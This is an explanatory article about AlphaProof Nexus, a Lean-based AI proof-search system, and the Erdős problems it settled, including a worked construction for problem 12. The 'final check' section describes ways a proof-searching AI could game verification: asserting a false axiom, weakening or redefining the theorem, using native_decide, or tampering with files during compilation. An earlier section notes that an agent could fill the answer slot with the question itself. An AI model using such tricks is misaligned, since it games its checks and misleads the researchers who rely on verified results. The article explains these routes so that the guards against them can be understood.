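# AlphaProof Nexus and the nine open Erdős problems it solved

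## Erdős problems, Lean and the announcement of May 2026

AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system from Google DeepMind that searches for mathematical proofs and writes them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does most of the writing. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that they ran the system on 353 open questions associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it settled nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures recorded in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Mathematicians also used it on research questions in graph theory, optimization, algebraic geometry and quantum optics.

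The twenty authors posted their preprint on 21 May 2026 and a revision on 8 June. The peer-reviewed version came out in *Science* on 8 October, and Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*, gave the Science Media Center Germany their assessments of it the same day. The main counts, 9 of 353 and 44 of 492, are the same in the first preprint and in the journal. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a Chinese newspaper report on the *Science* article, repeats them and adds that two of the nine Erdős problems had been open for more than fifty years. According to the technology news site The Decoder, anyone can download the Lean proofs from GitHub, along with some versions in ordinary prose. Schmitt pointed out that outsiders cannot run the system itself.

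### Erdős's questions and what "open" means

Erdős (1913–1996) spent years living out of a suitcase and staying with friends, and he posed thousands of questions in papers and letters to mathematicians around the world. He offered his own money as prizes for solving some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars.

For decades, nobody had collected Erdős's problems in one place. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces the present list to Thomas Bloom, an English number theorist now at the University of Manchester, who began collecting the problems for personal use in early 2023 and put a couple of hundred on a website. Erdős was often vague, so Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of a question. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. AI companies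 and their critics use "Erdős problem" to mean an entry on this site.

On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Some open problems have resisted serious attempts for half a century. Others may never have had a serious attempt, or may already have a solution in an old paper that never mentions Erdős. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, and Scientific American described most of that help as a souped-up literature search.

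The best measurement of how mixed the list is comes from another Google DeepMind project. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, took the 700 problems that were open in December 2025 and gave them to Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200 of these:

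| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new, for all or part of the problem | 5 |

Feng and colleagues thought none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. One of the eight old solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

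At the other end of the list are problems that experts do consider hard. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark from 68 of the 652 problems open in August, which Bloom chose for difficulty and mathematical interest. They gave five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. (This did not last long. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) notes that they settled many of the 68.)

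Solving nine open Erdős problems could mean finishing forgotten exercises or making real advances, so the significance of the result has to be judged from the problems themselves rather than their number.

### Lean in one small theorem

Lean is a proof assistant. A mathematician or a language model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the compiler checks that each step is valid. Translating ordinary mathematics into such code is called formalization. The example below formalizes the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even, with the last step of the proof missing.

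```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  sorry
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers a and b, a hypothesis `ha` that a is even, a hypothesis `hb` that b is even, and after the last colon the conclusion. The word `by` opens the proof. Each line below it is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. The first tactic unpacks the hypothesis about a: "even" means by definition that a equals some number plus itself, so the tactic produces a number m and the fact that a = m + m. The second does the same for b. At this point Lean displays the pending goal:

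```
a b m : ℕ
hm : a = m + m
n : ℕ
hn : b = n + n
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

Everything above the last line is available for use, and what follows the symbol ⊢ is still to be proved. The placeholder `sorry` tells Lean to take that goal for granted. The file compiles, with a warning, and it is a proof sketch: the structure is there and Lean has checked it, but there is a hole. To fill the hole, replace `sorry` with

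```lean
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

This line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers, does the remaining arithmetic. No goals remain, so the warning disappears and the theorem is proved.

The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. A prover can use any theorem in Mathlib in a single line, but it must first build whatever the library lacks. Feng and colleagues considered this a serious limitation of the formal approach, since only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean.

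An open problem looks like the example above, except that the whole proof is `sorry`. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of such statements from many areas of mathematics. The collection also holds a substantial set of problems for testing whether AI can turn known proofs into Lean. Because it keeps growing, its maintainers also publish frozen subsets for comparing systems fairly. The 353 Erdős statements came from this collection. The experiment covered only about half of the problems then open on Bloom's site because nobody had yet put the others into Lean. Five people, including Firsching, wrote both papers.

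### What the compiler does and does not guarantee

When Lean accepts a proof with no `sorry` and no extra assumptions, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. For practical purposes, that settles whether the argument is correct, however long or strange it is, so nobody needs to trust the language model that produced it.

The compiler cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, on paper, n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction between them stops at 0, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and a word-for-word transcription of the claim is false. A prover could refute the transcription in one line, and the refutation would compile. A Lean statement that misses the intended meaning is called a misformalization, and those in research problems are usually much harder to spot.

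Errors can also enter before a problem is translated into Lean. Feng and colleagues found slips and omissions both on the website and in Erdős's own writings. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then noticed that the paper's formulation was itself flawed, so even a perfect Lean translation would have reproduced the flaw.

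A compiled proof also doesn't show that the result is new. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been trying batches of problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and described it as the first that an AI had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977.

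### Earlier systems

AlphaProof Nexus gets its name and one of its tools from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with the Lean compiler checking its attempts. It trained on millions of problems translated into Lean by machine. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to a summary by Particle News, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the contest. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score, although it needed days of computation and the students had only hours.

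The second ancestor is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. This method suits problems where better answers get better scores. It is harder to apply to proofs because an incomplete proof has no obvious score, a problem that the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had to solve.

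A result from January 2026 was much closer to what AlphaProof Nexus would do. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to find an argument for Erdős problem 728, and Barreto then used Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, to turn it into a complete Lean proof. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the Lean file back into readable mathematics and called the problem the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

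Erdős and three co-authors asked how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Their version has trivial answers in which $a$ and $b$ are enormous, so the solvers first needed to exclude these by requiring $a$ and $b$ to stay below $n$ by a fixed proportion. The theorem is that, for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$, infinitely many examples satisfying this condition have a gap between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$.

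The proof sets $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$, so the gap is k. The condition is then that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, which can be checked prime by prime. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Kummer, the exponent of a prime p in $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. So m must produce many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. Large primes cause no trouble. For large M, a counting argument shows that the values of m that fail are too few to fill the interval from M to 2M, so a suitable m exists.

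This is a real proof of a modest result. Sothanaphan and Barreto have both pointed out that its strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Soon afterwards, Pomerance wrote a note extending the earlier work to similar results.

### Proofs in Lean and proofs in prose

The work on problem 728 began with an idea in prose, which was then translated into a Lean proof. A feature in Nature contrasts this approach with the one AlphaProof pioneered, in which the system writes the proof in Lean from the start. AlphaProof Nexus takes the second approach. Gemini edits a Lean file, and the compiler's error messages guide the next edit. Aletheia and many other systems do not use Lean at all.

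The case for working in Lean is mostly about human time. A language model can write candidate proofs far faster than experts can read them, and in Aletheia's case more than two thirds of the answers that survived its own checker, and that people could grade, were wrong. Lean would have thrown those out before anyone read them. Tsoukalas and colleagues make the same argument when they describe formal verification as a filter for deciding which proofs deserve human review. I would not stretch it further than that, though

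: if the Lean statements had contained the same misreadings, the 50 correct answers to unintended questions would have passed as well.

An advantage of writing proofs in prose is that a system can cite any theorem in the literature, whether or not Mathlib contains it. The most striking example came on 20 May 2026, one day before the AlphaProof Nexus preprint, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture of 1946. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs at a distance of exactly 1 grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose.

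That proof had to be checked by human readers. Nine prominent mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined version of the argument. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Few of the problems on Bloom's site could attract nine such readers. For the 353 statements that Google DeepMind tried, the Lean compiler checked the proofs instead.

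## How the agent searches for and checks a proof

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of a system that searches for proofs and uses Lean to check them, labelled A to D. In agent A, Gemini edits a Lean file and reads the compiler's error messages. Agent B also lets Gemini call AlphaProof. Agent C adds a shared collection of unfinished proofs to A, and agent D has both additions. Agent D tried all 353 Erdős statements and proved nine, and agent A later proved the same nine.

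### The input file

Every run starts from a Lean file with a complete statement and no proof. Comments in the file mark the only parts that the agent may change. An EVOLVE-BLOCK holds proof code, including any extra definitions and lemmas. An EVOLVE-VALUE holds an answer or a parameter that the agent must choose.

Take a toy question: is n² smaller than 2ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards? A file for it could look like this:

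```lean
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- (room for helper lemmas)
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem squares_question :
    (∀ n : ℕ, 5 ≤ n → n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n) ↔
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      (sorry : Prop)
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The agent must put `True` or `False` in the value slot and then prove that the question is equivalent to that answer. If it chooses `True`, it must prove the inequality for all n, and if it chooses `False`, it must find a counterexample. Many Erdős problems are yes-or-no questions, including problem 125, on how densely a certain set of sums fills the whole numbers. In the collection that supplied the 353 statements, the slot originally appeared as `answer(sorry)`.

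Lean checks that the answer in the slot leads to a valid proof, but it can't check that the answer is informative. An agent could copy the question itself into the slot and prove that the inequality holds if and only if it holds. Asked for the smallest number with some property, it could answer "the smallest number with that property". According to *Formal Conjectures*, someone with mathematical understanding still has to judge whether an answer is meaningful. The maintainers have since changed the format. They now state yes-or-no questions directly, so a prover tries to prove the statement or its negation. They put numerical answers in a separate definition whose type is fixed in advance.

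### Agent A: edit, compile, repeat

Agent A runs many copies of one loop in parallel, and Tsoukalas and colleagues call each copy a subagent. They all start from the same file and share nothing. When one finds a proof, the others stop.

A subagent works in episodes. In each episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets the current file and a single tool, search-and-replace, with which it swaps one piece of text for another. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors, and Gemini uses these to decide on the next edit. When Gemini ends the episode, a checking program called SafeVerify examines the result. What happens next depends on the state of the file:

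- If it passes and contains no `sorry`, the problem is solved.
- If it passes but still has a `sorry`, Gemini records what it has learned in a comment, and the next episode continues from this file.
- If it fails, the subagent throws the episode's work away and returns to the previous version.

Only the file carries over from one episode to the next, so any idea that Gemini didn't write into a comment is lost with the conversation. The instructions require the file to compile before an episode ends because otherwise the notes are lost along with the broken code.

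The design is a Ralph loop, a brute-force technique Geoffrey Huntley devised for coding agents that feeds errors back into a simple prompt until the program works. Tsoukalas and colleagues print their full prompt, and a fair amount of it is encouragement. They warn Gemini that the problem may be open, then mention George Dantzig, who solved two famous problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. They also tell it to "try to solve the problem in full, as if there is no next session", presumably because it would otherwise tend to leave the hard part for later.

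Access to the Lean compiler also makes a large difference to other models, which may help explain how such a simple loop can prove anything new. On a fixed set of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, none of them open problems, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write each proof in one go and 68% when it could use Lean along the way. GPT 5.6 Luna went from 26.5% to 62%. A language model that writes a long Lean proof without feedback will usually get some name or type wrong, and one such error keeps the whole file from compiling.

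### Agent B: AlphaProof as a tool

Unlike Gemini, AlphaProof uses a tree search guided by a network of 3 billion parameters, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The network takes a goal as Lean displays it and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how much proof remains. The search applies the tactics in Lean, which gives new goals, and concentrates on the branches that look best. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof scores such a split by its longest branch, which favours cutting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

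AlphaProof's training set contained about 80 million statements machine-translated into Lean. Even a wrong translation could be useful, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The training process randomly assigned each attempt to one or the other, so AlphaProof learned to do both.

This is useful when Gemini proposes lemmas that may be false. To prove the toy inequality by induction, for example, Gemini might propose the lemma that 2n + 1 is less than n² for every n. The lemma is false because for n = 2 it says that 5 is less than 4. A disproof from AlphaProof shows that the lemma needs a repair and that further attempts to prove it as stated would fail. With the extra hypothesis that n is at least 3, the lemma is true, and a proof from AlphaProof can go straight into the file. If AlphaProof runs out of time, the goal could be false or it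 could be true but too hard for AlphaProof, and Gemini has to choose its next step without that information.

AlphaProof runs out of time fairly easily in AlphaProof Nexus, where it typically gets only 400 simulations, or steps of the tree search, and has a hard time limit. For comparison, Hubert and colleagues found that 300 simulations were enough for about 30% of their past International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof also has a much more powerful mode, in which it generates variants of the target problem and trains on them before trying again. This mode took days at the 2024 Olympiad. Tsoukalas and colleagues left it off and used the computing power for Gemini instead.

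So Gemini has to find the strategy and cut the proof into pieces small enough for a quick search. A proof sketch for the toy inequality could have these pieces:

```lean
lemma gap (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : 2 * n + 1 < n ^ 2 := by
  sorry

lemma step (n : ℕ) (h1 : n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n)
    (h2 : 2 * n + 1 < n ^ 2) :
    (n + 1) ^ 2 < 2 ^ (n + 1) := by
  sorry

lemma squares (n : ℕ) (hn : 5 ≤ n) : n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n := by
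  induction n, hn using Nat.le_induction with
  | base => norm_num
  | succ n hn ih => exact step n ih (gap n (by omega))
```

The last lemma is the inequality itself, and its proof is complete apart from the two lemmas above it. It starts from the fact that 5² is less than 2⁵ and uses `step` to get from each n to the next. What remains for AlphaProof is routine algebra. (A real run would not need to split anything this easy.)

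### Agent C: evolution without a score

The subagents in agents A and B don't share their work, so if one finds a good first half of a proof and another finds a good second half, neither can build on the other's work. Agent C addresses this with a shared database of proof sketches. Every subagent takes its starting point from the database and returns its results to it.

The idea comes from AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and generates new candidates from the better ones. Its scores are easy to compare. For example, if the task is to pack as many discs as possible into a square, a program that packs 31 scores higher than one that packs 30.

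Lean checks only whether a proof sketch compiles and whether it is finished. Every sketch in the database compiles and none is finished, so these checks cannot rank them. Counting the remaining `sorry`s would not help either, because the untouched proof of `squares_question` has one, while the nearly finished sketch above has two.

Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced the missing score with rankings from Gemini 3.0 Flash, a faster model than the one that writes the proofs. It reads several sketches at a time and ranks them from best to worst. It is instructed to give the most weight to whether a strategy could reach the full theorem, and to mark down proofs by brute-force computation that would not extend to it. The quality of the gaps comes second. A `sorry` can stand in for a standard technical step but not for the key idea; gaps of the second kind are called "miracles" in the prompt. The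 rater should not automatically mark down a sketch because AlphaProof has failed to close a gap in it.

Logical correctness comes only third, but Lean has already checked every step outside the gaps. The main remaining logical risk is a gap that asserts something false, which the prompt lists separately as a critical flaw.

### From rankings to ratings

Each ranking, or match, involves seven sketches. Tsoukalas and colleagues settled on seven as a compromise between the information they got from each call and the amount of text the rater had to read. To combine many such rankings into one scale they used the Plackett-Luce model, which gives every sketch s a positive strength $\lambda_s$. The model treats a ranking as a series of draws. The winner comes from the whole group, with a probability proportional to its strength. The runner-up comes from the remaining sketches in the same way, and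 so on. The probability that seven sketches finish in the order 1, 2, …, 7 is therefore

$$
P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ 7)=\prod_{i=1}^{7}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_{i+1}+\cdots+\lambda_7}.
$$

If three sketches have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the model gives the strongest a 4/7 probability of ranking first, and the second then beats the third with probability 2/3. The chance that all three rank in order of strength is therefore 8/21, or about 38%, so a single upset is weak evidence of which sketch is better.

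In practice the strengths are unknown and the system has to infer them from the rankings. It starts from a broad prior distribution: $\lambda_s$ follows a Gamma(1, $r_s$) distribution, and the rate $r_s$ itself follows Gamma(1, 1). This allows for the occasional sketch that is far stronger than the rest. The system then uses Gibbs sampling, a method that draws plausible values of the strengths given all the rankings so far. It discards the first 200 draws, averages the next 1,000 for each sketch, and converts the average into a rating:

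$$
\text{Elo}_s = 1200 + 400\log_{10}\lambda_s^{\text{mean}}.
$$

Elo is the rating system that chess players use. A sketch of strength 1 gets 1200 points and a sketch of strength 10 gets 1600. Doubling the strength adds about 120 points. As in chess, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison.

The system also chooses which sketches to compare, since ranking seven unpromising ones would waste a call. For each place in a match, it draws one plausible strength for every sketch and picks the sketch with the highest draw. This often selects strong sketches, as well as sketches that have been in few matches, whose plausible strengths range widely. If the same sketch is picked twice, the system fills the spare place with a sketch whose strength is especially uncertain. If the rater returns a tie, the system breaks it at random according to the model.

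A language model's rating of an unfinished proof can be wrong, but a bad rating can't make the system accept a false theorem, because ratings only determine which sketches get more work. A mistake can waste computation or, at worst, keep provers from ever returning to a promising idea.

### Choosing the next sketch to work on

Always picking the top-rated sketch would be risky, since ten provers could spend the whole run on one dead end. Tsoukalas and colleagues use a rule called P-UCB, short for "Predictor + Upper Confidence Bound". It first keeps only the 64 sketches with the highest Elo ratings and rescales those ratings to numbers q between 0 and 1. Each sketch then gets the score

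$$
\text{score}=q+c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum V_i}}{v+1},
$$

where v is the number of times that provers have already started from this sketch, $\sum V_i$ is the total number of such visits to all the sketches that passed the cut, and c is 0.2. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose both 0.2 and 64 by trial. The first term rewards a high rating, and the second rewards neglect.

Suppose there are only four sketches, with 25 visits between them. The square root of 25 is 5, so the second term is 0.2 × 5 = 1 divided by v + 1. If the lowest rating becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the scores are:

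| Sketch | Elo | q | Visits v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1600 | 1 | 19 | 1 + 1/20 = 1.05 |
| Q | 1500 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 + 1/6 ≈ 0.92 |
| R | 1400 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 1/1 = 1.5 |
| S | 1200 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 0.5 |

R has the highest score even though it is only third by rating, because no prover has tried it. After one visit, its score falls to about 1.01, and P leads again with 1.05. If nothing else changed, P would now get four visits in a row before R got a second one, and S would wait much longer. In a real run, new sketches keep arriving and the ratings keep changing.

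### Agent D: putting the parts together

Agent D combines the shared database with AlphaProof. In the standard configuration, ten provers run in parallel alongside the raters, without waiting for one another.

An episode begins when a prover receives a parent sketch, selected by P-UCB, and two more sketches as inspiration. The prompt also contains the theorem, the parent's code and plan in ordinary language, and a record of what AlphaProof could and could not prove in earlier attempts. To vary the provers' approaches, the system sometimes adds an instruction at random, such as to break up the unsolved goals, combine ideas from earlier attempts, or try something new.

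Gemini may then make at most 90 edits and 5 AlphaProof queries. Each query sends off all the open goals in the sketch, so five queries can cover many more than five goals. In the prompt, Tsoukalas and colleagues tell Gemini that it has "a large number" of calls and must use them exhaustively. They also forbid it to cover several steps of reasoning with a single `sorry`, and ask it to remove irrelevant hypotheses from a goal before leaving it open.

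When the episode ends, the system checks that the sketch compiles and that the original theorem is intact. It then collects any remaining `sorry`s and looks each one up in the goal cache, a record of every subgoal that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved for any sketch in the run. If two provers both write the lemma `gap`, AlphaProof has to prove it only once. The cache also stores the tactics, so the second prover's sketch gets the finished proof immediately. If a prover proposes a lemma that AlphaProof has already disproved, the cache returns that result without another search.

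The lookup uses a hash, a short identifier computed from the exact goal and all its hypotheses, so the same claim with one extra hypothesis counts as new. When Gemini removes hypotheses that a goal does not need, it makes a match more likely and AlphaProof's search easier.

Goals that are not in the cache go to AlphaProof. If it proves all of them, the system has a complete proof and passes it on for the final check. Otherwise the sketch enters the database with its remaining gaps and AlphaProof's feedback on each, and the raters start comparing it with the others.

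Tsoukalas and colleagues concluded that sampling from the database helps only when it coordinates provers that run in parallel. When they ran agent D with a single prover, it did worse than agent A, which just continues from its last file.

### One run in outline

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with excerpts from one run. Gemini first fills in the value slot, which commits it to one answer and so to one theorem. Later, it sends AlphaProof a goal that AlphaProof can't prove. Gemini treats the goal as true but too large, and divides it into smaller lemmas rather than dropping the approach or reconsidering its answer. With these lemmas in place, the proof succeeds.

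The caption mentions three lemmas, but the printed excerpt of the edit shows two new ones and a restatement of the original goal, which is presumably the third. That would match the toy example, where `squares` combines `gap` and `step`.

The run shows why a failure from AlphaProof is still useful to Gemini. The failure shows which step needs attention, though not what is wrong with the plan, and everything around that step has already compiled. In a prose proof, only a reader's suspicion would single out the weak step.

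### The final check

A search for files without `sorry` can also turn up files that cheat. The crudest trick takes one line:

```lean
axiom shortcut : False
```

This tells Lean to assume a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The file compiles and contains no `sorry`. Less obvious tricks include weakening the theorem, or redefining a symbol so that the statement looks the same but has a different meaning.

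*SafeVerify*, an open-source program, guards against these. It takes two compiled files, the original with its gaps and the finished submission, and rechecks every declaration in both with Lean's kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. This exposes results added to Lean's internal records without a valid proof.

SafeVerify then compares the two files. The submission must contain every theorem in the original, with the same name and statement. Definitions must also be unchanged, except where the original left a `sorry` to fill in. The proof may use only three axioms, all standard in Lean. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, and the third is the axiom of choice. SafeVerify would reject the file because `shortcut` is not one of them. It would also reject a proof that used `native_decide`,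 a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code and leaves no proof for the kernel to check.

SafeVerify does not protect against malicious files that tamper with the computer's file system by running code while Lean compiles them. Its documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox, which AlphaProof Nexus does. By default, SafeVerify rechecks only the submitted file, not the libraries it imports, so the result still depends on an intact copy of Mathlib.

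SafeVerify cannot detect when a formal statement misstates the original problem, so the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect any reported solution to an open conjecture by hand before accepting that it settles the intended question.

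## Erdős problem 12, on sets that avoid a divisibility relation

Two of the nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus proved belong to problem 12 on Bloom's site, which concerns sets of positive integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. We call such a set good. For example, {5, 6, 8} is good because 5 does not divide 6 + 8 = 14, but {5, 6, 9} is not, because 5 divides 6 + 9 = 15.

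Erdős and Sárközy (1970), in *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, asked how large good sets can be. It is easy to build a good set containing about a third of the numbers below a given limit. For example, the whole numbers from 20 to 30 form a good set. For any number a in this set, two larger members add up to more than 2a but less than 3a, since the largest possible sum, 29 + 30, is less than 3 × 20. So a never divides their sum. Erdős and Sárközy believed that no good set could contain a larger share, and in 1997 Erdős offered $100 for settling a slightly weaker bound. Bedert (2023), in *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy about sequences with no term*, proved the original bound for all sufficiently large limits.

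An infinite good set can't maintain this density. If 5 is an element, the larger elements can't include both a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 and one that leaves remainder 4, because 5 would divide their sum. The same goes for remainders 2 and 3, and at most one larger element can be a multiple of 5. So the larger elements use only about half of the possible remainders. If the set contains many elements with no common factors, each one again roughly halves the numbers still allowed. Erdős and Sárközy used this argument, with some extra work for elements that share factors, to prove that every infinite good set has density 0.

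Density 0 still leaves a lot of room. Write A(N) for the number of elements of a set A up to N. Problem 12 has three parts:

- (i) Is there an infinite good set with $\liminf_{N\to\infty} A(N)/\sqrt N>0$? In words, can A(N) stay above some fixed positive multiple of √N once N is large enough?
- (ii) Is there a constant c > 0 such that every infinite good set has $A(N)<N^{1-c}$ for infinitely many N?
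- (iii) Is the sum of 1/a over all elements a of an infinite good set always finite?

Erdős and Sárközy thought the answers to (ii) and (iii) were probably yes. The agent proved that the answer to (i) is yes and the answer to (ii) is no.

The "lim inf" in part (i) is essential. In their summary table, Tsoukalas and colleagues ask only that A(N) exceed a multiple of √N infinitely often. Erdős and Sárközy had already done far better than that in 1970, using good sets that are very dense up to certain values of N but have enormous gaps in between. The Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12* uses the lim inf, so a set with such gaps would not count.

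### Squares of primes

The 1970 paper's best example of a set that stays reasonably dense at every scale was the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (9, 49, 121, 361 and so on). If such a prime p divides a sum of two squares q² + r², it must divide both q and r. This is impossible when q and r are other primes, so p² never divides q² + r². The set has about √N/log N elements up to N.

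Erdős kept asking for something better. In particular, he wanted to know whether the nth element could be smaller than n², which would bring A(N) up to about √N. Elsholtz and Planitzer (2016), in *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P*, came close. They multiplied several of these primes together before squaring, and gave each product an extra factor that identifies how many primes went into it. The extra factor prevents products of different lengths from interfering with one another. Their set has at least a constant times

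$$
\frac{\sqrt N}{\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2(\log\log\log N)^2}
$$

elements up to N, which is still a little short of √N.

Schoen proved in 2001 that A(N) is less than $2N^{2/3}$ if no two elements share a factor, and Baier lowered this upper bound to just over $3N^{2/3}/\log N$ in 2004. Neither bound applies to the agent's sets, whose elements do share factors.

### Keeping the blocks apart

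The agent built its set for part (i) from blocks, clusters of numbers separated by long gaps. Each block has its own odd prime, starting with 3 for the first, 5 for the second and 7 for the third. Every element of a block is a multiple of that block's prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block.

| Elements of | Remainder mod 3 | Remainder mod 5 | Remainder mod 7 |
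|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | any | any |
| Block 2 | 1 | 0 | any |
| Block 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Later blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that each combination of remainders occurs, and that it recurs at intervals equal to the product of the primes involved. For block 2, the matching numbers are 10, 25, 40 and so on, in steps of 15. For block 3, they are 91, 196, 301 and so on, in steps of 105.

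Now suppose a is in block 1 and b is in a later block. Then a is a multiple of 3, and b leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Since c is larger than a, it is either in block 1, with remainder 0, or in a later block, with remainder 1. So b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2, and a cannot divide it because a is a multiple of 3. If a is in block 2, the same argument works with 5 in place of 3, and so on for every block. The prime 2 would not work, because two remainders of 1 would add up to an even number.

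### Inside a block

To space out the elements of a block, the agent used a function f, where f(n) is the number obtained by reading the binary digits of n in base 3. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and 101 in base 3 means 9 + 1, so f(5) = 10. The values of f are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, ...

No three of these values are equally spaced. If f(x) were halfway between f(y) and f(z), then f(y) + f(z) would equal 2f(x), which has only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3. Adding f(y) and f(z) involves no carrying, so each 0 must come from 0 + 0 and each 2 from 1 + 1. Then f(y) and f(z) would have the same digits, so they would be equal.

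Block i is the set

$$
B_i=\{P_i+V_i\,f(y) : 0\le y<X_i\},
$$

where $P_i$ is the starting point, $V_i$ is the product of the first i odd primes, and $X_i$ is the number of elements. Steps that are multiples of $V_i$ don't change any of the remainders in the table, so the whole block inherits them from $P_i$.

The agent chose $P_i$ large enough that every element of the block lies between $P_i$ and $1.1P_i$. For a, b and c in the same block, (b + c)/a is therefore between about 1.8 and 2.2. If a divides b + c, the quotient must be 2, so a is halfway between b and c. The function f makes that impossible, so the set is good.

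### Counting the elements

The agent put $X_i=\lfloor\sqrt{P_{i+1}}\rfloor$ elements in block i, which is the square root of the next block's starting point, rounded down. If N is in the gap after block i, then N is less than $P_{i+1}$, so block i alone contributes roughly √N elements or more. If N is inside block i, the previous block contributes about $\sqrt{P_i}$ elements, which is at least about $\sqrt{N/2}$ because N is less than $2P_i$. So A(N) is at least about 0.7√N for every large N.

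It remains to check that so many elements fit into a block. The function f has $2^k$ values below $3^k$. For block i the agent took $k=(i+20)^3$ and started the block near $10V_i\cdot 3^k$, so all $2^k$ values were available without making the block too wide. The block needs $\sqrt{P_{i+1}}$ elements, where $P_{i+1}$ is roughly $10V_{i+1}\cdot 3^{(i+21)^3}$. There are enough values if $P_{i+1}$ is at most $4^{(i+20)^3}$. This holds because 4 is enough larger than 3 to outweigh the primes and the slightly larger exponent on 3. Without the added 20, the inequality would fail for the first few blocks. The added 20 also makes even the smallest element of the set thousands of digits long.

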